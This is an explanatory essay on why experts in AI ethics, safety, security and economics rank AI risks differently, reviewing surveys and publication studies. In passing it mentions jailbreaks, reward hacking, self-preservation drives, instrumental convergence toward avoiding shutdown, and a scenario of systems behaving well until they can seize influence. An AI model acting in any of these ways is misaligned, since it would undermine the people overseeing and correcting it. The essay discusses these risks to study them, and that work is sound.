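# Why Experts From Different Fields Rank AI Risks Differently

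## The groups of experts and what a risk ranking contains

Experts on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about which risks matter most, and much of the disagreement is between fields. The best-known dispute is between people who study discrimination and other social harms of AI and people who study how very capable systems might escape human control. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, describe it as a struggle over scarce resources such as attention, preparedness and funding. Computer-security specialists and economists have their own lists of risks.

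Suppose a minister asks four people which AI risk should come first. The ethics researcher would probably name discrimination by systems that already make decisions about people. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) cites a health algorithm in use that referred too few Black patients for care. That harm has happened, and researchers have measured it. The safety researcher would more likely name loss of control, in which a system more capable than its overseers pursues a goal nobody intended. The worst version of this has not happened, but it might be irreversible, in which case a remedy developed afterwards would come too late.

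The security specialist would name attackers who hijack AI systems or use them to attack others. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* that a fault triggered by accident once in a million times may work every time for an attacker who controls what triggers it. The economist would name lost jobs and an unequal split of the gains, because even a modest change in wages or employment affects millions of households. All four answers are sensible, but they are caricatures, since many people in each group would answer differently.

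### Who the groups are

Ethics researchers study accountability and the social harms of AI systems, such as unfairness and discrimination. They come from the sciences, the social sciences and the humanities. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the field's roots to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. When a system does harm, ethics researchers look for the cause in the institutions around it and the history reflected in its data, and they ask whose interests its objective represents. Much of their work appears at two conferences that began in 2018, FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency) and AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society).

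Safety researchers study how capable AI systems fail or act against human intentions. Their work centers on alignment, or making systems pursue what people intend. Roytburg and Miller begin their account of the field with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. A 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, then restated this concern as five engineering problems. They include reward hacking, where a system scores well on its objective without doing what its designers wanted, and scalable oversight, which means supervising systems on tasks that people cannot easily check. The field has no peer-reviewed conference of its own. Its papers appear at general machine-learning conferences, as preprints and as blog posts, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had to gather many of them by hand from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

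Security specialists study how attackers misuse or break systems and how to defend against them. They start from a threat model, which describes who might attack, what the attackers want, what they can do, and what they can access. The boundary between security and safety is disputed. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) separates the two by intention, assigning unintended failures to safety and deliberate attacks to security. Qi and colleagues add that safety work traditionally protects the world from the system, while security work protects the system from attackers.

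Their example is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its own restrictions. Critics consider a jailbroken model's bomb-making instructions naive and see no practical danger in them. A security specialist considers the jailbreak a failure regardless of how useful the instructions are, because the guardrail was supposed to hold and did not. This kind of work appears at computer-security conferences and at newer ones such as SaTML (Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning).

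Economists and other social scientists study how AI affects growth, work and the distribution of income. They publish in journals and in working papers that circulate well before the journal version. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, is typical in its choice of outcomes, which include labor force participation and GDP growth. Some economists also study a subject associated with safety researchers, the risk that AI causes an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects). *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), named after the slang term for the probability of such a catastrophe, examines how much a planner would pay to bring that probability to zero.

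Economics is a discipline with its own degrees and fairly standard training. Ethics and safety are interdisciplinary communities that people join by working on a problem, and many work on several. Roytburg and Miller sorted 6,442 conference papers by counting words from a list of safety terms and a list of ethics terms. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had a record that mixed the two vocabularies. The test is generous, because a single word from the other list is enough to make a paper "mixed". Even so, the result suggests that the two communities overlap.

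Studies group experts differently. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* compares academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) sorts people by professional role, such as safety researcher, academic or industry employee. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) counts anyone who published at a leading machine-learning conference in 2022 as an AI researcher. Someone who studies deceptive models at an AI company and published at one of those conferences in 2022 would be a company employee in the first study, a safety researcher in the second and an AI researcher in the third.

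Studies of publications have the same problem. *AI safety* (2020), an early count of the literature, included ethics, fairness, policy and privacy as areas of safety research, which would make most of today's ethics researchers safety researchers. Silva had a language model assign every paper to exactly one class, so a paper that belongs to both fields is counted in only one. Silva acknowledges that the definitions given to the model were the main design decision. Any figure for the distance between the fields therefore depends partly on how someone sorted the people or papers beforehand.

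### The choices inside a ranking

A risk ranking orders risks by how much attention or effort they deserve. To see what goes into one, it helps to start with a single risk. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced risk analysis to three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does happen. Each answer gives a triplet (s, p, x) of a scenario, its probability and its damage, and the risk is the whole set of triplets:

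R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

A ranking has to squeeze each such set into one position on a list. The usual way to do it is expected loss, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size and summed over the scenarios:

E = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + p_N x_N

Aven (2010) lists this as only one of several definitions of risk in use, and a hypothetical example shows why it does little to settle how risks should be ranked. Suppose faulty hospital software kills 1,000 people every year, and each year there is a 0.1% chance of a pandemic, engineered with the help of AI, that would kill a million. The expected loss is 1,000 deaths a year in both cases. Kaplan and Garrick thought it misleading to equate a rare, large harm with a frequent, small one, which they called "clearly not the same thing at all".

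Two experts could accept every number in this example and still rank the risks in opposite orders, and more data would not change either ranking. One thinks a society can absorb steady losses but may not recover from a sudden collapse, and so puts the pandemic first. Expected disutility, another item on Aven's list, allows for this by multiplying each probability by how bad the outcome is, so a million deaths at once can count as more than a thousand times as bad as a thousand deaths. The other expert puts the software first because its victims come from the same few poor districts year after year, and because an identifiable hospital is responsible.

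Experts with identical values can also rank risks differently. Suppose two experts care only about minimizing expected deaths. One thinks the yearly chance of the pandemic is 1%, which makes 10,000 expected deaths, and the other thinks it is 0.001%, which makes 10. This difference alone reverses the order of their lists.

Older research on risk mostly compared experts with the public. Kunreuther and Slovic (1997), in *Science, Values, and Risk*, reported that experts tended to equate risk with expected yearly deaths, whereas the public also gave weight to dread, control, fairness and future generations. In the dispute over AI, each of those extra considerations has support among experts.

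Before calculating any risks, someone has to decide which harms to list and how to divide them up. The US National Academies give an example from chemistry: an assessor can examine dioxins, a narrow class of compounds, or chlorine, which takes in thousands of compounds. Lists of AI risks have the same problem. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 24 AI risks, a survey in several anonymous rounds in which experts see each other's answers and may revise their own. The list included both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". According to the study's notes, an AI system that helps somebody make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both. Merging the two categories, or splitting either, could change the ranking even if the experts' beliefs stayed the same.

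A risk ranking also needs a common scale for different kinds of harm. Saeri and colleagues used a scale from 1 to 5, on which the top level meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial damage, or intangible harm to a whole civilization. Read literally, those thresholds equate one death with $100,000. The researchers warn that the thresholds may not be equivalent and that experts may have focused on whichever kind of harm was easiest to quantify. If so, two experts who both answered "4" may have had quite different events in mind. But any list that combines deaths, lost money and lost rights relies on some exchange rate between them, even if it is unstated.

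The next choice is whose harm to count and what total to divide it by. Kunreuther and Slovic retell a case from American coal mining. Between 1950 and 1970, accidental deaths per ton of coal fell sharply, while accidental deaths per employee rose slightly. Mining had become safer from the perspective of a government that needs a given amount of coal, but slightly more dangerous from that of a union leader. Both conclusions rest on correct figures from the same mines. A similar difference arises when a company reports its model's average error rate and an ethics researcher reports the error rate for the worst-served group.

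A risk ranking also depends on its time horizon, the period over which harms count. The Delphi study used five years, from late 2025 to late 2030. An expert who expects a disaster in 2035 and none before then should give it a probability of zero in this study, however terrible it would be.

The remaining parts of a risk ranking are probability and the evidence for it. Kaplan and Garrick distinguished frequency, which comes from counting the results of repeated trials, from probability, which expresses a degree of belief. The hospital deaths in the example give a frequency, but the 0.1% for an AI-assisted pandemic could only be a degree of belief, because nobody can count such pandemics. Kaplan and Garrick argued that when data are insufficient, there is nothing else to use. A field's evidence standard is the kind and amount of evidence it requires before it treats a risk as established. A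 researcher with a stricter standard may leave the pandemic off the list until someone demonstrates a working pathway.

Assessments of social harms, like those of catastrophes, can depend on judgment as well as counts. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) rates biased output from a language model on the kind of grid that safety engineers use for accidents. The severity is "critical", because discrimination or incitement may injure several people, and the likelihood is "occasional", between one in a thousand and one in ten. The grid puts a harm that concerns ethics researchers into engineering terms, but choosing the severity and likelihood still takes judgment. These choices, along with who pays the expert, are the explanations usually proposed for why the fields differ.

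### Severity, concern and priority

"Which risk matters most?" can mean at least three things. Severity is how bad the harm would be if it happened. Concern is how worried someone is overall, which depends on likelihood and much else. Priority is where the next unit of money or effort should go. Saeri and colleagues asked their panel about severity and concern separately, and also asked who is vulnerable and who is responsible.

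Public debate conflates how likely a risk is with how much priority it deserves. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement, reproduced in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Its signatories held that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gives no probability, so someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can sign it along with someone who puts it at 50%. *Expert Survey* (2025) covers a separate question, which areas of research on AI reliability and security are most promising, and a promising area may well address a middling risk.

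The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) faced this problem in 1987, when it assessed and ranked 31 of its programs by risk. Some people wanted to set budgets directly from such rankings, a policy that Shifrin's *Not by Risk Alone* describes under the slogan "worst first". But the Illinois Municipal Review (1990) reported that the agency's leaders also wanted to know how feasible the fixes were, how much they would cost, and which actions would bring the most benefit.

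Suppose $10 million of software testing would prevent 300 of the 1,000 yearly hospital deaths, while the same sum spent on pandemic defenses would cut the yearly chance of the pandemic from 0.1% to 0.09%, saving 100 lives in expectation. If the aim is to save the most lives, the next $10 million should go to the hospitals, even for someone who dreads the pandemic far more. Once the easy software fixes are in place, pandemic defenses may become the better use of the money. Unlike severity, priority depends on what other people are already doing, so an expert may call a risk grave and still advise against spending more on it.

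A ranking also doesn't show how much worse one risk is than another. One expert may think the top risk is a hundred times worse than the next while another thinks the two are almost equal, and their lists will look the same. *Augmenting the deliberative method for ranking risks* addresses this by adding a step that converts the ranking to a ratio scale.

### Stated and inferred rankings

Researchers can ask experts for their ranking, which gives a stated ranking, or infer one from what the experts work on. The two can differ greatly. Kunreuther and Slovic wrote that most of the EPA's budget in the years before 1997 had gone to hazardous waste, chiefly because the public thought it the most serious environmental threat. The agency's technical experts thought other hazards deserved higher priority, so a ranking inferred from the budget would have misrepresented their views.

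Publication counts can mislead in the same way. A statistician may work on fairness because good data exist and the topic fits her training, while believing that AI-enabled weapons are a more serious problem. She may also think that enough people already work on weapons. Her papers are therefore weak evidence of what she fears, though they do show where her effort went, which helps identify what a field neglects.

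Stated rankings also have weaknesses. Answering a survey takes little effort, and the answers depend on the wording, the time horizon and a list of options that someone else wrote. If the statistician said in a survey that weapons worried her most and then went back to her fairness paper, the survey and a publication count would place her on opposite sides of the divide, although both would be accurate.

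## What surveys show when experts are sorted by field

Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, comparing safety researchers with other AI researchers. He emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% replied. Most of the people he emailed had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The rest included about 100 doctoral students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts, and fellows of ERA:AI, a fellowship in Cambridge that hosts safety researchers. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) and said what kind of work they did. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

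| Statement (mean agreement, 1 to 5) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
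| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

The groups differ most on how serious the danger is and whether people could simply switch off a misbehaving system, and they agree more on what to do. Academics and industry respondents both agreed, on average, that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and industry respondents rejected the idea that safety work wastes time more firmly than any other group. Across the whole sample, 43% thought catastrophic risks were overstated and 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% held both views. These views are compatible, because a person can think a risk is overstated and still think it deserves researchers' attention.

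The averages for safety researchers come from very few people. The percentages Field reports for each profession are consistent with 86 respondents, including 8 safety researchers. Every mean for this group is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. Most of the safety researchers came from the ERA:AI fellowship, which also funded the survey. With seven raters, one person changing an answer from 1 to 5 would raise the mean by 0.57. The 0.36-point gap between safety researchers and academics on self-preservation could therefore easily be chance. The 1.7-point gap on whether risks are overstated is probably too large to be chance, but it is still based on a few people, mostly from one program.

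Field concludes that experts hold one of two worldviews, "AI as a controllable tool" or "AI as an uncontrollable agent". People who expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that an off switch will always work, and to want AGI sooner. People who expected AIs to develop self-preservation drives tended to think researchers should worry about catastrophe. But the worldviews are clusters of statements. Field linked two statements if their answers correlated at 0.25 or more, a fairly low bar, and did not sort the respondents into groups, so many of them may hold some beliefs from each worldview.

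### Does familiarity lead to concern?

The survey also tested how well people knew the vocabulary of safety research. One term was "instrumental convergence", the idea that capable systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, because those subgoals help achieve almost any goal. For example, a system built to win at chess and one built to run a power grid both fail if someone switches them off, so avoiding shutdown serves either goal.

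According to the abstract, only 21% of the experts had heard of the term, but in the body of the paper 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. There, 63% had either never heard of the term or only heard of it. The other 37% knew at least a little about it, so at least 37% must have heard of it.

Respondents who knew the term better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. The difference looks larger for another term, scalable oversight. Among respondents familiar with it, 15% agreed that we can always just turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that skepticism about safety may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

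If so, teaching people the arguments should make them more concerned, and the survey included a small experiment on this. Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings. In the first, Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, explained the alignment problem. The second was Bill Joy's older warning about other technologies, and the third was Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid scenario of the near future. The fourth, used as the baseline, was a WIRED news article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Answers shifted slightly toward concern after the readings, but too little to rule out chance. This is weak evidence against the knowledge explanation, because only 87 people got past the readings, or about 22 per text, and a five-minute excerpt is very little exposure compared with years of work in a field.

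A much larger survey, described in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, had a similar result. In 2023 the group asked 2,778 AI researchers how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought about it little or very little gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, the same as the median for the whole sample. Those who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. So a researcher can arrive at a substantial probability without any background in the safety literature.

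The association looks stronger among students. In the *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024), the 98 respondents who had taken a computer-science class on AI were more likely than the 175 who had not to agree that extinction risk deserves to be taken seriously. But students choose their classes, and a class on AI may not cover safety arguments.

Concern could also lead to familiarity. Someone who already worries about losing control of AI has a reason to read about it, and will soon come across instrumental convergence. A survey that measures familiarity and concern at the same time cannot distinguish this from the knowledge explanation. Field also found that the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with standard machine-learning concepts. A skeptic could argue from this, with as much justification as Field, that concern comes from not knowing enough machine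 learning.

Membership in a community could produce the whole pattern. ERA:AI fellows learn the vocabulary through their work, and many presumably applied because they were already worried. Suppose the seven or eight safety researchers in the sample scored about two standard deviations above everyone else on familiarity with instrumental convergence. They rejected the statement that risks are overstated so strongly that they alone would generate a correlation of roughly −0.23, even if familiarity and concern were unrelated among the other respondents. The paper reports the correlation only for the full sample, so its finding that the least concerned are the least familiar may reflect little more than the difference between safety researchers and everyone else.

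### Earlier surveys

A survey that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran between 2012 and 2014 found a gap between fields. They approached about 550 people with some claim to expertise in AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a blog post that summarizes several such surveys, reports that people in the philosophy of AI and other speculative areas put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20%, while technical AI researchers put it at around 7%. According to the post, the least speculative people may have thought the question too silly to answer. If they were mostly technical researchers, the true gap was wider.

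Carlier, Clarke and Schuett later surveyed only people who worked on AI safety and governance. The median estimate was about 10%, as Astral Codex Ten reports, but individual answers ranged from 0.1% to 100%. This thousandfold range among people who all chose to work on the same problem is much wider than the threefold gap between Müller and Bostrom's groups, though group averages naturally differ less than individual answers do. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), who did not conduct a survey, similarly observe in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that people with similar training, in the same organization and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about risk.

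Carlier, Clarke and Schuett also asked what kind of catastrophe was most likely, supposing that AI had caused one. The options were:

- a superintelligent system that appears suddenly and pursues goals nobody tested;
- many systems that behave well until they have a chance to seize influence;
- a slow loss of control as AI optimizes measurable stand-ins for what people value;
- a war between countries brought on by AI;
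- deliberate misuse by people;
- something else.

Respondents rated the five named scenarios roughly equally, and "something else" higher. People in policy leaned somewhat toward war and misuse, and people in technical work toward systems that optimize for the wrong thing. Astral Codex Ten's estimate of the difference, from the graphs, is about 10% against 15%. This resembles the divide between fields, but it is smaller and occurs within one field. People may choose to work on the risks that already worry them, or working on a risk every day may make it seem more serious.

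Machine-learning researchers as a group have no such shared starting point. In autumn 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote to 3,030 authors from NeurIPS and ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, and received 524 responses (17%). Each respondent saw five issues drawn at random from a list of 13 and rated, from 0 to 3, how important it was for companies and governments to manage them carefully over the next ten years. The five highest-rated issues were bias in criminal justice, the safety of autonomous vehicles, failures of critical AI systems, data privacy and mass surveillance. These include concerns from both sides of the ethics and safety dispute.

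Almost every issue scored around 2.5. Hiring bias and technological unemployment scored about 0.3 points lower, and only competition between the US and China scored much lower, at 1.8. When people can rate every issue as important, their ratings give little indication of which they would put first.

Zhang and colleagues also found that 68% of respondents wanted AI safety to have higher priority. Their definition of safety included making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following their operators' intentions, so an engineer who wanted self-driving cars to brake more reliably could agree without being worried about extinction. In a similar survey in 2016 the figure was 47%, but that survey defined safety more narrowly, as research aimed mainly at minimizing risks rather than improving capabilities. The broader definition may explain some of the increase.

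### The 3% who named existential risk

In June and July 2024, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked AI researchers an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 people who wrote an answer, 3.4% named existential risk. This is the best-known recent figure, published in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026) and covered by *Nature* in April 2026, and it seems to show that AI researchers hardly worry about extinction. However, only 10.6% gave the most common answer, malicious use, which was followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs.

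The ranking depends on how the researchers grouped the answers. They gave separate codes to alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Together with existential risk, these make up at most 10.4% of answers, about the same as malicious use. The total could be lower because one answer could receive up to three codes. Merging codes can also put malicious use further ahead, since nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

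Karanam, who coded most of the answers herself, also notes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few people who wrote about misuse described a specific case. Some may have meant students cheating on essays, while others may have meant engineered pandemics, which are far more severe.

O'Donovan and colleagues call the 3% a corrective to the emphasis on long-term, speculative risks. That figure shows that extinction is not the main worry of most AI researchers, but not that they dismiss it. No worry was named by more than 11% of respondents, and the low figures for bias (4.5%) and privacy (4.0%) don't show that researchers dismiss those risks either.

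The survey does not report results by field but compares other groups. About the same share of respondents in universities and in industry named existential risk. Among women, 8% named bias, compared with 4% of men. Among people who thought AGI inevitable, 5% worried about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not. This worry seems to have depended more on what people expected of the technology than on where they worked.

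Researchers look far more alarmed when asked other questions. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) reports that 36% of researchers in natural language processing thought it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe this century on the level of all-out nuclear war. The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in early October 2026, and 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The same person could give extinction a 5% chance, call a catastrophe plausible, and name misinformation as her greatest worry.

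In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who regretted taking part in an AI Impacts survey, objected that its questions raised human extinction without saying how it would happen. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. An open question avoids suggesting extinction to respondents, but it records only the worry that comes to mind first. For comparing fields, it matters more that everyone gets the same question. Comparing the 10% from Carlier, Clarke and Schuett's safety and governance researchers with the 5% from AI Impacts mixes a difference between groups with differences in wording and date.

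### Who answers, and which fields are missing

Even when every field gets the same questions, comparing the answers can mislead if different kinds of people reply in each field. Skeptical academics may ignore an invitation to a survey about AI safety, while safety researchers have good reason to reply. The academics who reply would then be more concerned than academics in general, and the survey would understate the gap between the two groups. Skeptics who reply in order to object would have the opposite effect. AI Impacts tries to limit such effects by paying respondents and describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 15% of the people it contacted in 2023 took part. O'Donovan and colleagues offered no payment and report a response rate of 7.6%, but this counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 responses they analyzed come to about 4% of the 99,516 people they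 invited.

Respondents also choose their own labels. Someone who works on alignment at a company could have ticked either "industry" or "AI safety" in Field's survey, and she may be more likely to choose "AI safety" the more worried she is. If so, the comparison partly measures how concern affects people's choice of label.

When a survey is small, a few colleagues can also skew the results for their field. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, before 2050. The highest estimates, from 60% to 80%, came from three mathematics professors at one university in Gothenburg, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Their high estimates more likely reflect conversations among colleagues than greater fear among mathematicians in general.

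Larger panels do not necessarily solve the problem. In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, experts rated the severity only of risks within their own expertise, so a difference between two risks' scores may reflect who rated each one.

These surveys hardly reach ethics researchers and security specialists. Field's survey offered respondents a choice between academia, industry and AI safety, so a university researcher who studies discrimination would have counted as an academic, alongside people who design neural networks. Zhang and colleagues sampled two machine-learning conferences, and AI Impacts sampled six general AI venues, none of them FAccT, AIES or a security conference. O'Donovan and colleagues drew their sample from preprints categorized under artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision or language. The preprint server has separate categories for computers and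 society and for cryptography and security, and ethics and security researchers who posted only there would not have received an invitation. The sample included some social scientists who study AI, but the results do not show their answers separately.

Economists are better covered, because *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports their forecasts as a separate group. But forecasts of growth and employment do not show whether an economist would rank job losses above cyberattacks or discrimination. A direct comparison of the four groups would need samples from each field's conferences and journals, large enough that a few unusual respondents would not skew the results. It would also need to give everyone the same list of risks and the same time horizon.

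## Which risks ethics and safety researchers study

Where surveys are inadequate, published papers can be used to infer how ethics and safety researchers rank risks. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 3,555 papers from the two fields, retrieved up to July 9, 2025.

For ethics research, they collected all 1,775 papers that AIES and FAccT had published since 2018. For safety research, they started from their own earlier review of 383 papers, *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), and added papers from laboratories and individual researchers, which brought the safety total to 1,780.

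The review drew on a search of two databases for AI papers containing words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". The largest group of papers dealt with noisy or unusual data, and few discussed existential risk directly. The review concluded that safety research is much broader than its reputation. But a search for "robust" will find papers on robustness regardless of what safety researchers care about most, and the review left out the online forums where many of them discuss existential risk.

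The papers added later also vary widely, because the laboratories include Google Research and Meta. *Blockwise Self-Supervised Learning at Scale*, for example, is about training neural networks, and its co-authors include Yann LeCun, a prominent skeptic of existential risk from AI. The safety papers therefore come from a wider group than the people who worry about losing control of AI.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh listed 60 ethics risks and 56 safety risks. One of them then read each paper's title and abstract and assigned it up to three risks, with the papers and the options in random order. Nobody independently repeated the assignments, so it is unclear how often a second reader would have chosen differently.

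### What each field studies almost alone

Injustice and a lack of recourse appear almost only in the ethics papers. An AI system can cause injustice, for example, by adding to the disadvantages of a group that already has little power. People lack recourse when, for example, a bank's software rejects a loan application and the applicant cannot find out why or what she would have to change to be accepted. Ethics researchers also worry about algorithmic management, in which software supervises workers, for instance by assigning shifts and tracking how fast people work.

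Safety researchers are almost alone in studying reward tampering. Many AI systems learn by maximizing a numerical reward, and an outsider who interferes with that signal can teach the system the wrong behavior. Safety researchers also study self-improving agents, which make themselves more capable and could then use their new abilities to improve again. They study robustness failures too, such as when an image classifier does well in tests but makes mistakes on blurred photographs.

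These are the topics that set the fields apart, but most of them are not what the fields study most:

| Ethics risk | Papers | Safety risk | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in automated decisions | 843 | Poor modeling choices | 282 |
| Lack of suitable fairness measures | 319 | Robots and other physical systems | 154 |
| Lack of recourse | 97 | Self-improving agents | 37 |
| Algorithmic management | 22 | Design of biological, chemical or nuclear weapons | 21 |
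| Job loss and wage polarization | 15 | Reward tampering by outsiders | 3 |

These counts don't measure how much safety researchers worry about each risk. Poorly chosen models were counted 13 times as often as AI-designed weapons, but hardly anyone in the field would call them 13 times as worrying. Modeling choices come up in almost any machine-learning paper, whereas weapons research needs specialist knowledge and may be too dangerous to publish.

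The two fields also study some of the same topics, though not always for the same reason. For example, both study systems whose inner workings people cannot follow. Ethics researchers often want an explanation that helps the person affected by a decision, while safety researchers more often want to monitor and control the system. A paper count puts both kinds of work under the same risk.

### How often the fields engage with each other

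Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also examined how each field's papers treat the other field. They had GPT-6 Luna, a language model from OpenAI, read the 3,536 papers whose full text was online and give each one two scores from 1 to 4. Engagement measures how directly a paper discusses the other field's positions or the tension between the fields. Integration measures how far it brings the concerns of both into one framework. Counting 3 and 4 as high gives four modes:

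| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | low | low | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | low | high | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Critical bridging | high | high | 1.19% | 2.14% |
| Radical confrontation | high | low | 1.48% | 0.34% |

Huang and colleagues' 2024 paper is an example of compartmentalized coexistence. They asked members of the public how a language model should behave and used the answers to train one, combining methods from both fields but hardly discussing safety researchers' concerns. In critical bridging, researchers address the disagreement and look for joint work. Prunkl and Whittlestone did this when they argued that dividing AI risks into near-term and long-term ones fuels conflict. Radical confrontation means rejecting the other field's view of the problem. For instance, some ethics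 researchers argue that people who fear losing control of AI systems assume the systems work far better than they do.

Overall, 95.4% of the papers were disengaged, and the other 163 fell into the remaining three modes. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but their scores don't show whether an omission was deliberate. A paper that proves a theorem about fair rankings gets low scores because loss of control is irrelevant to its topic. About 20% of the disengaged papers proposed ways to make systems more robust, and none of the bridging or confrontational papers did, which suggests that many disengaged papers are ordinary technical work.

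The study doesn't give the same figure for two neighboring fields that are not in dispute, such as computer vision and language processing, which would be a useful comparison. It did find that 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never refer to the other field. That is better evidence of distance between the fields, though it doesn't show hostility either.

Open hostility is rare but more common in ethics papers, 26 of which are confrontational, compared with 6 safety papers. The difference may partly reflect where people publish, because FAccT and AIES accept critical essays, while safety researchers can attack the other field in blog posts, which the study would not have counted.

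The small numbers also depend on how well the model scored the papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked this by scoring 272 papers themselves. These were all 172 papers that the model had initially placed in one of the three rare modes, plus 100 randomly chosen disengaged ones. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two coders agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, both of which are weak. They then read the model's reasons where the scores differed and changed their own scores when persuaded. This raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62, but the human scores were no longer independent of the model's.

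The finding that most papers are disengaged probably holds despite this. Even if the researchers had agreed with the model on all 100 disengaged papers in the sample, they could not rule out that it had mislabeled 3% of all the papers it called disengaged, or about 100 papers. Even then, disengagement would still be above 92%. Kappa may also overstate the problem, because it seems to count a 1 against a 2 as a disagreement, although both scores are low and lead to the same mode.

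The comparison of confrontational papers is less reliable. Ethics papers were about four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational, and the difference was statistically significant. But the test assumes that every paper was classified correctly. If ten of the 26 ethics papers classified as confrontational belonged in another mode, the ratio would fall below three. Ethics papers do seem more likely to be confrontational, but how much more likely is uncertain.

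### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller studied collaboration, which does not require judging a paper's attitude. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning or AI in general, five cover language processing, and the other three are AIES, FAccT and SaTML. They searched the papers for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, which left 11,831. A language model then removed papers that were not mainly about either subject, leaving 6,442. Of these, 2,959 contained only ethics terms, 2,874 only safety terms, and 609 both.

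Only 1,349 of the papers came from AIES and FAccT, so more than half of the papers with only ethics terms must have come from other conferences. Many of these probably deal with bias in language models, since language conferences supplied a third of all the papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took their ethics papers only from AIES and FAccT, so their sample may reflect the interests of those two conferences better than the interests of everyone who studies the social harms of AI.

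Roytburg and Miller's main result concerns homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. They measured it as the share of co-author links that join two people from the same field, among authors with at least two papers. The result was 83.1%. Their figures imply that safety authors account for about 55% of the ends of these links and ethics authors for 45%. If people chose co-authors without regard to field, the expected share of links within a field would be:

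0.55² + 0.45² ≈ 0.51

So 17% of links cross between the fields, compared with about 49% under random mixing.

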